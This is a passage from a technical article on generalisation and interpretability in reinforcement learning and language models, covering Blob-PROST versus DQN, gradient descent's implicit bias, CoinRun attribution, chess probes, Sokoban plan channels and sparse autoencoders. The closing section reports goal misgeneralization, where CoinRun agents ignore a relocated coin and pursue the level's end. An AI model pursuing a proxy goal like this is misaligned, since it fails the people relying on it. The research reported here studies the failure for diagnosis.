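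DQN also receives the four most recent frames, so it can detect movement. Liang and colleagues added offsets between objects on the current screen and those on the screen five frames earlier, which raised the average score in 40 of 49 games.

Finally, DQN's small filters can detect objects. Liang and colleagues imitated this by replacing pixels with blobs, which are patches of a single colour. The result, Blob-PROST, has 114,702,400 possible features. It did better than both its predecessors in 29 of the 49 games, but in Asterix it scored half as much as the version without blobs, perhaps because the blobs merged separate objects.

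Blob-PROST had 24 trials on each game, with the same number of training frames as DQN. Its middle-ranked trial beat DQN's single reported trial in 21 of 49 games, and its best trial did so in 32. DQN reached at least 75% of a human player's score in 29 games, compared with 20 for Blob-PROST's middle-ranked trial and 34 for its best.

Liang and colleagues considered a principled comparison of Blob-PROST and DQN "essentially impossible". DQN's developers had reported one trial per game, using the weights that had scored best during training, while Blob-PROST's scores came from the end of training. DQN's developers had also ended training games whenever the agent lost a life, which Liang and colleagues chose not to do. Liang and colleagues judged Blob-PROST competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. DQN seemed to have an advantage in games such as Breakout that require a view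 of the whole screen. Features describing pairs of objects cannot easily provide that view.

Even with these caveats, the results suggest that DQN's success came more from general assumptions people had built into its architecture than from features it learned for each game.

Blob-PROST's rule is entirely fixed, and each of its features can be explained in a sentence, but nobody could read through the whole set. Most of the features never occur because screens contain few blobs, from 6 per frame in Pong to 412 in Battle Zone. Even so, two successive screens with 412 blobs each could switch on roughly 250,000 features. A computer can count the features that two screens share, but a person would struggle to judge whether all of that sharing was sensible.

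In many of the 24 trials on the game Up 'n Down, Blob-PROST improved steadily until its score suddenly plunged and never recovered. The features were the same before and after the collapse. Liang and colleagues used these collapses to criticise reporting an agent's performance at its best moment, but they did not trace the cause. An engineer debugging a collapse could in principle trace a bad value back through the updates, but each trial involved 40 million decisions.

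A fixed rule can therefore be as hard to survey as a learned one. Blob-PROST still has one advantage over a network, because the number of features two screens share never changes. An engineer who works out how one screen affects another can use the answer throughout training, whereas the equivalent figure for DQN applies only to one set of weights.

### Sutton's claim about gradient descent

If people supplied much of DQN's good generalisation through its architecture, they may do so in other systems too. Sutton claimed to Patel that researchers always supply it. He argued that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a system has seen, but that nothing in the procedure favours solutions that generalise well over those that don't. His main evidence was catastrophic interference, and he added that modern deep learning uses no automated technique for promoting transfer between states.

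Sutton considers it a deficiency that good generalisation depends so heavily on human design. He wants algorithms that produce it without researchers having to search for it. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" likewise argues against relying on human knowledge in AI.

Researchers' choices can have large effects. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, gave agents the same tasks in different formats, such as a short list of state variables or an image. The format often affected performance more than the difficulty of the underlying task, as measured by standard metrics.

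Patel replied with the example of language models that write code. A programmer can meet the same specification in many ways, whereas Sutton had said that a mathematics problem may have only one solution. Early models wrote sloppy code, and later ones moved towards designs that developers prefer. Sutton answered that nothing in the algorithm caused this and that people had kept fiddling until it worked.

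The example shows that generalisation improved, but not why, because developers changed the training data, model size and training methods over the same period. Sutton also pointed out that we don't know what information such models have already been trained on, which makes them poor evidence for either side.

### Evidence that gradient descent has preferences

The claim is easier to test by keeping the data and the architecture the same and checking which solution gradient descent reaches. Suppose a robot trains with its charger always at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its value function has two features, "at the charger" and "at the right end", which are both 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If the correct value at the charger is 1, any two weights that add up to 1 will fit. Gradient descent that starts from zero changes both weights equally, so it ends with 0.5 for each.

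Suppose the designer had coded the second feature as 2 instead of 1. Its weight would grow twice as fast as the first feature's, and training would end with weights of 0.2 and 0.4. The second feature would contribute 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the value. If someone moved the charger to the left end, the robot would value the empty right end at 0.8 and the charger at 0.2.

Researchers call this kind of bias the implicit bias of gradient descent. In both versions of the example, gradient descent selects the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Whether this bias is good depends here on how a person scaled a feature, which is close to Sutton's point.

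In some cases the preference seems clearly useful. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a proof by Soudry and colleagues about two classes that a flat boundary can separate. Many boundaries would fit, but gradient descent moves towards the one with the widest margin on either side.

A rival explanation is that generalisation comes mostly from the architecture. According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so it hardly matters how one finds them. The natural test is to draw weight settings at random until some fit, then compare them with those found by gradient descent. Earlier experiments of this sort had given conflicting results.

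Drawing weights at random takes far too long except on tiny problems, so Pakman and colleagues used a method from statistical physics to estimate how well a typical network that fits the training data would do. They studied small image classifiers in which every weight was either +1 or −1. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical version of their basic network that fit those images classified 28.5% of new images correctly, while a version trained by gradient descent classified 58.7% correctly. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank in most of their comparisons as the training data grew, although in one deeper network it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images.

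The results at 30 images are hard to reconcile with a strict version of Sutton's claim. Gradient descent found networks that generalised much better than typical networks with the same architecture that fitted the same training images. But a network picked at random from those that fitted 600 images would get three quarters of new images right, so the architecture and the data can achieve a good deal without gradient descent.

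Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that whether a network needs gradient descent to generalise can depend on its shape. They studied a simplified model that multiplies several matrices together to recover a large table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. Random guessing generalised worse as the matrices became wider, until it did no better than ignoring the data. It generalised better as the number of matrices increased, until it was perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments, so in this model wide networks need it to generalise well, but sufficiently deep ones do not.

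Sutton was most concerned about learning from data that arrive in sequence, which is when catastrophic interference arises. Neither Pakman and colleagues nor Alexander and colleagues tested this, because both trained on fixed sets of data. Pakman and colleagues also took their new images from the same collections as their training images, so their results don't show whether gradient descent avoids shortcuts that fail on other collections.

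The evidence therefore counts against the claim that gradient descent never favours good generalisation, but supports the weaker claim that people cannot rely on it to do so. An engineer also cannot find the resulting rule in any one place. The robot valued the empty end of the corridor at 0.8 because the charger never moved in training, someone had coded a feature as 2, and gradient descent started from zero. Nobody had specified the 0.8, and changing any of these three things could have changed it.

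## Reading the internal representations of trained systems

An engineer could explain why the corridor robot valued the empty end at 0.8, because the robot had only two weights and a person had named the feature behind each one. A neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody names the features that training produces. To interpret a network, researchers usually start with its activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. The weights stay the same once training ends, but the activations change with every input, so a researcher can look for activations that rise and fall with something recognisable, such as a coin on the screen.

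Such a reading describes how the trained network represents situations. An engineer would still have to calculate the kernel to find out how further training on one situation would affect another.

### Why single units respond to unrelated things

The simplest method is to choose one unit, collect the inputs that activate it most and see what they have in common. This sometimes works. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) mentions units in an image classifier that correspond to snow or mountain tops. But many units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things.

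A common explanation is superposition. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by storing the features as overlapping combinations of activations. Suppose a network has to record coins, enemies and boxes with only two units:

| Object on screen | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
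|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Box | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect coins by multiplying the two activations by the coin's pair of numbers, 1 and 0, and adding the results. This gives 1 for a coin and −0.5 for an enemy or a box, and a rectified linear unit replaces the negative results with zero. The same method works for enemies and boxes. The network can therefore tell the three objects apart, even though unit 1 responds to all of them and no single label would fit that unit.

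The readings become less accurate when objects occur together. With a coin and an enemy on screen, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the reading for each object falls from 1 to 0.5. With all three objects on screen, the activations cancel out, leaving no record of any object. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur at the same time.

### Attribution in a CoinRun agent

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player must dodge enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end of the level. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network to play it for about 2 billion time steps, then built an interface for examining what the network had learned. The game generates each level at random, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. It received a reward only for the coin, so its value function estimated the chance of finishing the level, slightly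 discounted for delay.

The interface relies on attribution, which divides credit for one output among the activations in a layer. The researcher chooses an input, a layer and an output such as the value, and the method returns a positive or negative share for each activation. A simple version multiplies each activation by the gradient of the value with respect to it, but this can miss an activation's effect when the value has levelled off. For example, suppose the value increases by the same amount as an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. If the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, so the simple version gives the activation no credit, even though it raised the value by 1.

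The CoinRun researchers used integrated gradients, which avoids this mistake. The method raises the activation gradually from zero to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the increase and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives the correct credit of 1. For a whole layer, the method raises all the activations together, and the credits add up to the difference between the value the network actually outputs and the value it would output with the whole layer set to zero.

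In this sense, attribution accounts for all of the output, but the shares don't show what any activation represents or how the earlier layers computed it.

### Matrix factorisation and the interface

In a convolutional layer, the responses of one detector across the picture form a channel. The layer the researchers examined had 32 channels, so attribution gave them 32 numbers for each position in each frame. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce these to a few recurring patterns.

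This method approximates a table of non-negative numbers as a small set of patterns and the amount of each pattern in each row. For example, suppose three positions have the values (2, 4, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) in three channels. Two patterns, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are enough to rebuild the table. The first position contains 2 of the first pattern, the second contains 1 of it, and the third contains 3 of the second pattern. Real tables don't fit this neatly, so the rebuilt table differs from the original.

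The researchers separated the positive and negative values in attributions from a few thousand frames, then applied the factorisation. They labelled each pattern by hand after looking at the parts of the frames where it was strongest. Some labels were clear, such as "coin", but others were less certain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", or ended in a question mark.

The pattern for coins also responded to a white square in the top left of the picture, where the game displays the agent's speed. Coins never appeared in the left half of the picture, so the network could use the same detector for both without confusing them. This is another way for a unit to become polysemantic. The researchers found the second response only after sorting the examples by position.

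The finished interface gave each pattern a colour and drew its attributions over each frame of the game, so a viewer could see which objects were raising or lowering the value. Usually coins raised it and enemies lowered it, but some attributions had the wrong sign. The researchers' best guess was that the cause was objects that tend to appear together. If both a coin and a long wall appear at the end of every level, the network can raise the value by 2 points by adding 1 for each, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. Different values of the corridor robot's two weights could likewise produce the same result.

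### Failures and "hallucinated" objects

The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. The researchers examined a few of these failures step by step and could usually tell what had gone wrong. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent moved too far to the right, and when the buzzsaw came back into view, it was too late to avoid a collision. In another, the platform ahead moved below the edge of the frame during a jump, and the agent fell short of it. The network had no memory and chose each action from the current frame alone, so anything out of view could not affect its choice. Bad luck often contributed too, because the agent sampled its actions at random from its policy's probabilities.

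The researchers selected these cases by hand, so they show that diagnosis was possible but not how often it would succeed. A careful viewer might also have guessed the causes from a video of the game. Two other errors would have been much harder to notice by watching the agent, because they didn't affect its behaviour.

To find the network's perceptual errors, the researchers searched for steps that had turned out much better or worse than the value function predicted. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%, and the interface showed that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network had mistaken the agent, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The researchers called these errors hallucinations. Each was brief, but a longer one could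 presumably have changed the agent's actions.

The interface left more unexplained in unusual frames like these than in ordinary ones. In one hand-picked ordinary frame, ten combinations of position and pattern accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution. In unusual frames, a large part of the attribution often fell outside all the patterns, and the interface could show it only as an unlabelled remainder. The researchers had weighted every frame equally when looking for patterns, so rare events had little influence on the results. The labelled patterns were also incomplete, since later hand edits to the agent indicated that it had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

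### The layers that stayed unreadable

All these readings came from the third of the network's five convolutional layers. The researchers found the other layers much harder to interpret. Earlier layers seemed mostly to contain memorised arrangements of colour, and later layers mixed combinations of objects in ways the researchers could not decipher.

They also tried feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it strongly activates a chosen unit. The method produces recognisable shapes for many image classifiers. For CoinRun, it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer except the first, and none of their changes to the method helped noticeably. They suspected that the network identified objects by small groups of pixels, a shortcut that works within the game but behaves unpredictably on artificial images.

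The layer was also readable in part because of the network's design. The researchers had started from an architecture with twelve convolutional layers and reduced it to five, partly to make it easier to interpret. They thought this change probably mattered most, because it concentrated object detection in one layer.

### The diversity hypothesis

The readable layer detected objects, and the game randomised the arrangement of objects but hardly varied its colours and basic rules. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training situations vary enough at that level. With too little variety, a network can do well by memorising details instead of learning features that work across many situations.

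The researchers tested this by training agents on different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers separately judged how many of the features that the interface identified were readable.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% |
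| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98–99% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels, so their training scores showed no problem. The researchers examined one of these agents and found that its value estimate rose smoothly throughout a level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

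The readability scores are much less reliable than the performance scores. The researchers warned that the scoring was subjective and noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features readable and the other only 9%. Neither knew the number of training levels, but they could partly infer it from how smoothly the value rose. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated the trend. They described the results as illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

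The trend is probably too large to be explained entirely by disagreement between two people, but it was not steady. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the agents completed about ten percentage points more of the unseen levels, while their average readability score fell slightly. If the hypothesis holds more widely, the agents most likely to fail in new situations would also be the hardest to read, which would be a problem for debugging.

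### Maps of a deep Q-network's states

An earlier approach compared whole patterns of activations instead of interpreting individual features. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, trained deep Q-networks on three Atari games and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states. They then used t-SNE to plot each state as a point on a map, placing states with similar activations close together. To work out what the clusters meant, they coloured the points by hand-designed features, such as the number of enemies or the position of the ball, which they had to write programs to extract from each game.

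In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The map separated states where the agent was still digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall from states where the tunnel was finished. One cluster contained states where a fault in the game let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states values as high as those with a finished tunnel, although the screens looked different. Zahavy and colleagues took this as evidence that the network was grouping states by what happened next as well as by how they looked.

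In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Human experts score about 100,000 points, but the agent scored about 5,000. The values it assigned to states did not rise when a diver was available or on board. Zahavy and colleagues also made saliency maps, a form of attribution that shows which pixels most affect the output. These maps and the agent's behaviour suggested that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies and shot at them.

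The saliency maps also suggested that the networks relied on the pixels that display the score. This reliance might explain why the best Breakout agents of the time stopped at around 450 of the 896 available points, since the second screen of bricks looks like the first except for the score. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without those pixels to test this, but did not do so.

The maps also helped reveal a problem in the training setup. At the start of a game, a deep Q-network has no earlier frames to take as input, so its designers filled the missing ones with zeros. On the maps, these starting states formed their own clusters, with the wrong values. Zahavy and colleagues proposed repeating the first frame instead.

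A map like this shows which states a network represents similarly, but a person must work out why. It also covers only the layer the researchers recorded. McGrath and colleagues found that some information in AlphaZero was easy to recover from early layers but much harder from later ones, so they warned that maps of the last layer alone may miss important parts of the computation.

### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

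AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether it had developed concepts that human players use. They took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions for properties such as king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player has both bishops.

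McGrath and colleagues looked for each concept in AlphaZero's network with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations. Training a probe requires the activations for many inputs and the correct answer for each input. If z is the list of activations for one input, a linear probe predicts w·z + b, where training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Each block of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights to make the probe rely on only a few activations. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others.

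They reported the result for numerical concepts as

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe did no better than guessing the average. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, the probe predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after ten of the network's twenty blocks. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with greater accuracy in later blocks. The network was apparently computing at least one move ahead before AlphaZero's separate search began.

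Some concepts remained hard or impossible to predict, especially ones involving pawns. The network may still represent them. A concept may depend on many activations, while the penalty favours probes that use few, or the network may encode it in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. A concept such as "threats" also depends on the seriousness assigned to each threat, which may differ between AlphaZero and Stockfish.

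McGrath and colleagues found one such difference by looking at the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 of these positions where the probe overestimated White's chances, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows an exchange of pieces to its end, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the capture, but AlphaZero's network does.

A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe may instead have found something that usually accompanies the concept, such as the long walls that accompany coins in CoinRun. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured correlation, not causation.

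A probe also finds only the concepts that people think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero. The researchers checked that another AI system could learn each concept, then had four grandmasters study chess puzzles based on the concepts. They considered only concepts that a few activations could represent linearly, so they may have missed much of what AlphaZero has learned.

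### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agents with the DRC architecture play it well, although they learn by trial and error without a built-in model of the game. A DRC network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, carries them from one move to the next, and performs several rounds of computation before each move.

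Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to test whether a model-free agent plans ahead. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had worked out the answers.

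Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

The researchers then changed the agent's plan in levels that had a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that led into it. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels where it only had to walk, compared with about 30% when the researchers used random weights. Where it had to push a box along the route, it took the long one in 56% to 81% of levels, compared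 with 4% to 32% with random weights. The agent was therefore using, at least in part, the information that these probes had found.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of another DRC network and found 59 "path channels", which represented the future path of a box or the agent. For example, one was active on the squares from which the agent would later push a box to the right. Stopping the 59 path channels from carrying information between moves lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

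Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. An active "push right" channel on one square activates the same channel on the next square along. Other weights extend the route backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along the route until the route disappears. When two directions are active on one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one usually remains active.

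This reading showed that the agent preferred short paths because they usually connected a box to a target sooner, a reason that the reward did not specify. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a longer path should have had a lower value, but the strength of the path channels did not reflect the length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. They also made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which allowed an agent trained only on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 level.

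They argue that the earlier probes found a predictive rather than a causal representation, because the probes gave weight to channels that merely accompanied the plan. That seems too strong for box movements, where changing the agent's next action through a probe worked 82.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% through the channels themselves. For the agent's own movements, the gap was much wider, at 20.7% compared with 53.2%.

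This reading is unusually detailed but still partial, as Taufeeque and colleagues could find no meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. The network's design also made their work easier, because every activation belonged to a particular square of the board. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained from different random starting points, but all of these had the same architecture and played the same game.

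### Sparse autoencoders in language models

Researchers have no board to compare a language model's activations with. The model splits text into short pieces called tokens and, in each layer, gives every token a long list of activations. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each list is a sum of many overlapping features, which researchers have to separate without knowing in advance what they are.

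A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It turns each list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then uses f to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original list. A typical training objective is to minimise

(squared length of x − x̂) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term favours explanations that use few features at once. In the example with coins, enemies and boxes, an autoencoder with three features could recover all three objects from the two polysemantic units. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, or by asking another language model to look at them. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts to look for.

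The autoencoder leaves the difference x − x̂ unexplained, and the penalty guarantees that this difference won't be zero. If a single feature of true strength 1 is present and the autoencoder has found its exact direction, training chooses the strength f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder assigns a strength of 0.9 and leaves out a tenth of the activation. A larger λ tends to produce fewer active features, which are easier to read, but leaves out more of the activation.

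The features may also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights by mid-2024. It lists known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when the autoencoder starts training from a different random state. An engineer who finds a feature in only one of several autoencoders has less reason to think that the model itself uses it.

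### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't show how a model combines them to produce an answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. They start with a prompt and the model's answer, and produce a graph of the steps between them. In one version, they replace some of the model's components with approximations made of sparse features, then use attribution to measure how much each feature contributes to later ones. If a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the capital of" with "France", the graph might lead from the tower's name to a feature for Paris, and then to one for France.

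Researchers can test individual steps of a model's computation by activation patching. They run the model on an altered prompt, restore one activation to the value it had on the original prompt, and see whether the original answer returns. Naseem notes that this takes a lot of computation because a large model has so many combinations to test, and that automated searches may miss circuits spread across many components.

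The graph inherits the errors of the approximations it uses. Even if it is right, it covers little of the model's behaviour. A graph for one sentence about Paris would not show whether the model handles a sentence about Rome the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations Lindsey and others published in 2025 for one of Anthropic's Claude models apply only to the prompts they studied. The planning rules for Sokoban, by contrast, come from the weights and apply to every board.

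### What a language model is ready to say

Some recent work looks only for content that the model could put into words. An early method, the logit lens, takes activations from the middle of a model and applies the calculation that normally converts the final activations into next-token probabilities. It shows how the prediction develops from layer to layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew and other researchers at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients showing how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages the effects of activations on the model's eventual output over many contexts to read out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" at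 a given moment.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that the lens can read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate it in a band of intermediate layers and compare it to the global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing remains automatic.

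For debugging, how much lies outside the J-space matters more than the comparison with the brain. According to a blog post by the company Apolo, the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variance in the activations. Variance does not measure influence on the model's output, so this small share could still have a large effect on it. But a shortcut that the model could not describe might lie entirely outside the J-space.

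## Checking whether a reading is correct and predicts failure

A reading of a network can be faithful and still fail to predict what it will do in new situations. If the corridor robot trains only with its charger at the right-hand end, "the value is high at the charger" is true of every training run, but it isn't enough to predict where the robot will go when someone moves the charger. Conversely, an observer who has watched many such robots may correctly predict that this one will go right without knowing anything about its weights.

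### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed testing whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. This is stricter than checking whether the map highlights something sensible, as people often do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, sometimes throughout the network and sometimes in a single layer, and compared the maps before and after. Whatever a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that helps with debugging should change when the weights do.

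The simplest example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If training produces the weights 3 and 0, a gradient map marks only the first input. Replacing them with random weights of 0.5 and −2 changes the map, so the gradient passes the test. A method that only traced the outlines of objects in a picture would fail, because it would give the same map for the trained and random networks. Its maps might still look convincing, since people expect an explanation to pick out objects.

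In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could not learn what the pictures showed. For a picture of the digit zero, most methods produced maps that looked very similar to those from a properly trained network. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

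That verdict may have been too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the pictures. It used pictures that each contained several objects, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight only the object its network had to name. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient.

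The pictures with several objects make a better test because the experimenters know roughly what the right map is, which is usually unknown. Passing the random-weights test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a map with every sign reversed would depend on them just as much.

### Changing the game

In reinforcement learning, researchers can test a saliency map by changing the situation it is supposed to explain. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) did this in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, using versions of Atari games in which they could move individual objects. When an agent playing Breakout opens a tunnel through the bricks, saliency maps often highlight the area around it, but this alone does not show that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels.

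If that explanation were right, the highlighting should follow the tunnel to other parts of the wall. Atrey and colleagues moved the pattern of bricks sideways and found that the highlighting depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The original map accurately showed which pixels affected the output in that frame, but it was a mistake to draw a general claim about tunnels from it.

They recommended using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the game. This requires a game that researchers can edit and someone who thinks of the right edit. For example, moving the tunnel would not reveal that an agent also relied on the displayed score.

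### Changing the activations

Researchers can also test a reading by changing the network's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reading predicts. Bush and colleagues did this when they pushed a Sokoban agent towards a longer route. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a messier problem, giving a language model tasks on live websites with a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model chose something not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

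A linear probe could partly predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given a random invalid action and a random valid one, it would assign the higher risk to the invalid one about 80% of the time. Adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. With the dataset's mix of valid and invalid actions, that would correct about 28 of every 100 actions and make about 5 invalid.

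The probe had therefore found something that affected behaviour but did not explain the errors. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. Aghzal and colleagues also tried to locate the components responsible for the errors. Their best combination of changes amplified one layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and weakened the feed-forward parts of three layers, which process each token separately. It corrected only 8.9% of the invalid actions. Strengthening a single feed-forward layer tenfold could produce invalid actions, but these were gibberish, unlike the plausible search boxes the model normally invented.

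Aghzal and colleagues used activation patching to show that the list of actions affected the model's answer. When they corrupted the list and then restored one set of activations, the probability of the original answer rose by up to 0.36, compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. They still could not tell which property of the list led to an error. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same action before and could recover it from its history even when the list was corrupted, so no single account of where the model got its answer would have covered all the valid steps.

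### Many explanations for one small network

A reading may pass every test that researchers apply and still have rivals that pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. There is more than one way to compute this:

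- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right output for all four possible inputs, so the outputs cannot show which one the network uses, if either.

Méloux and colleagues first searched a tiny network for circuits by deleting different sets of units and connections and keeping every remaining part that still computed XOR perfectly by itself. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its units as logical operations that matched the activations, and found 536 on average. This gave 45,543 explanations of the same network.

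Méloux and colleagues then started from the formulas and used interchange interventions. Suppose the hypothesis is that some unit stores "A or B". The researcher runs the network on the inputs 0 and 0, but replaces that unit's activation with its value from a run on 1 and 0. In the first formula, "A or B" is now 1 while "A and B" is still 0, so the output should change from 0 to 1. The hypothesis passes if the network's output agrees with the formula after every such swap. They tested two formulas and found 159 perfect matches to parts of the network, including some for each formula.

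The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

These totals overstate how many different explanations an engineer would have to choose between, because Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in a different place as a separate explanation. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But the example with two formulas shows that passing an interchange test does not establish that a reading is the only correct one.

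One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control. For XOR, all the explanations predict the same outputs, so an engineer could use any of them for prediction. But if 85 circuits can each compute XOR alone, an engineer who tries to repair the network by disabling the one they found might change nothing. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

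### The coin experiment

The best-known test of whether anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new situations uses CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

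An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the raw score can be misleading. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how often this happens using a baseline agent, which got the moved coin 55.50% of the time. The normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their scores are not directly comparable.

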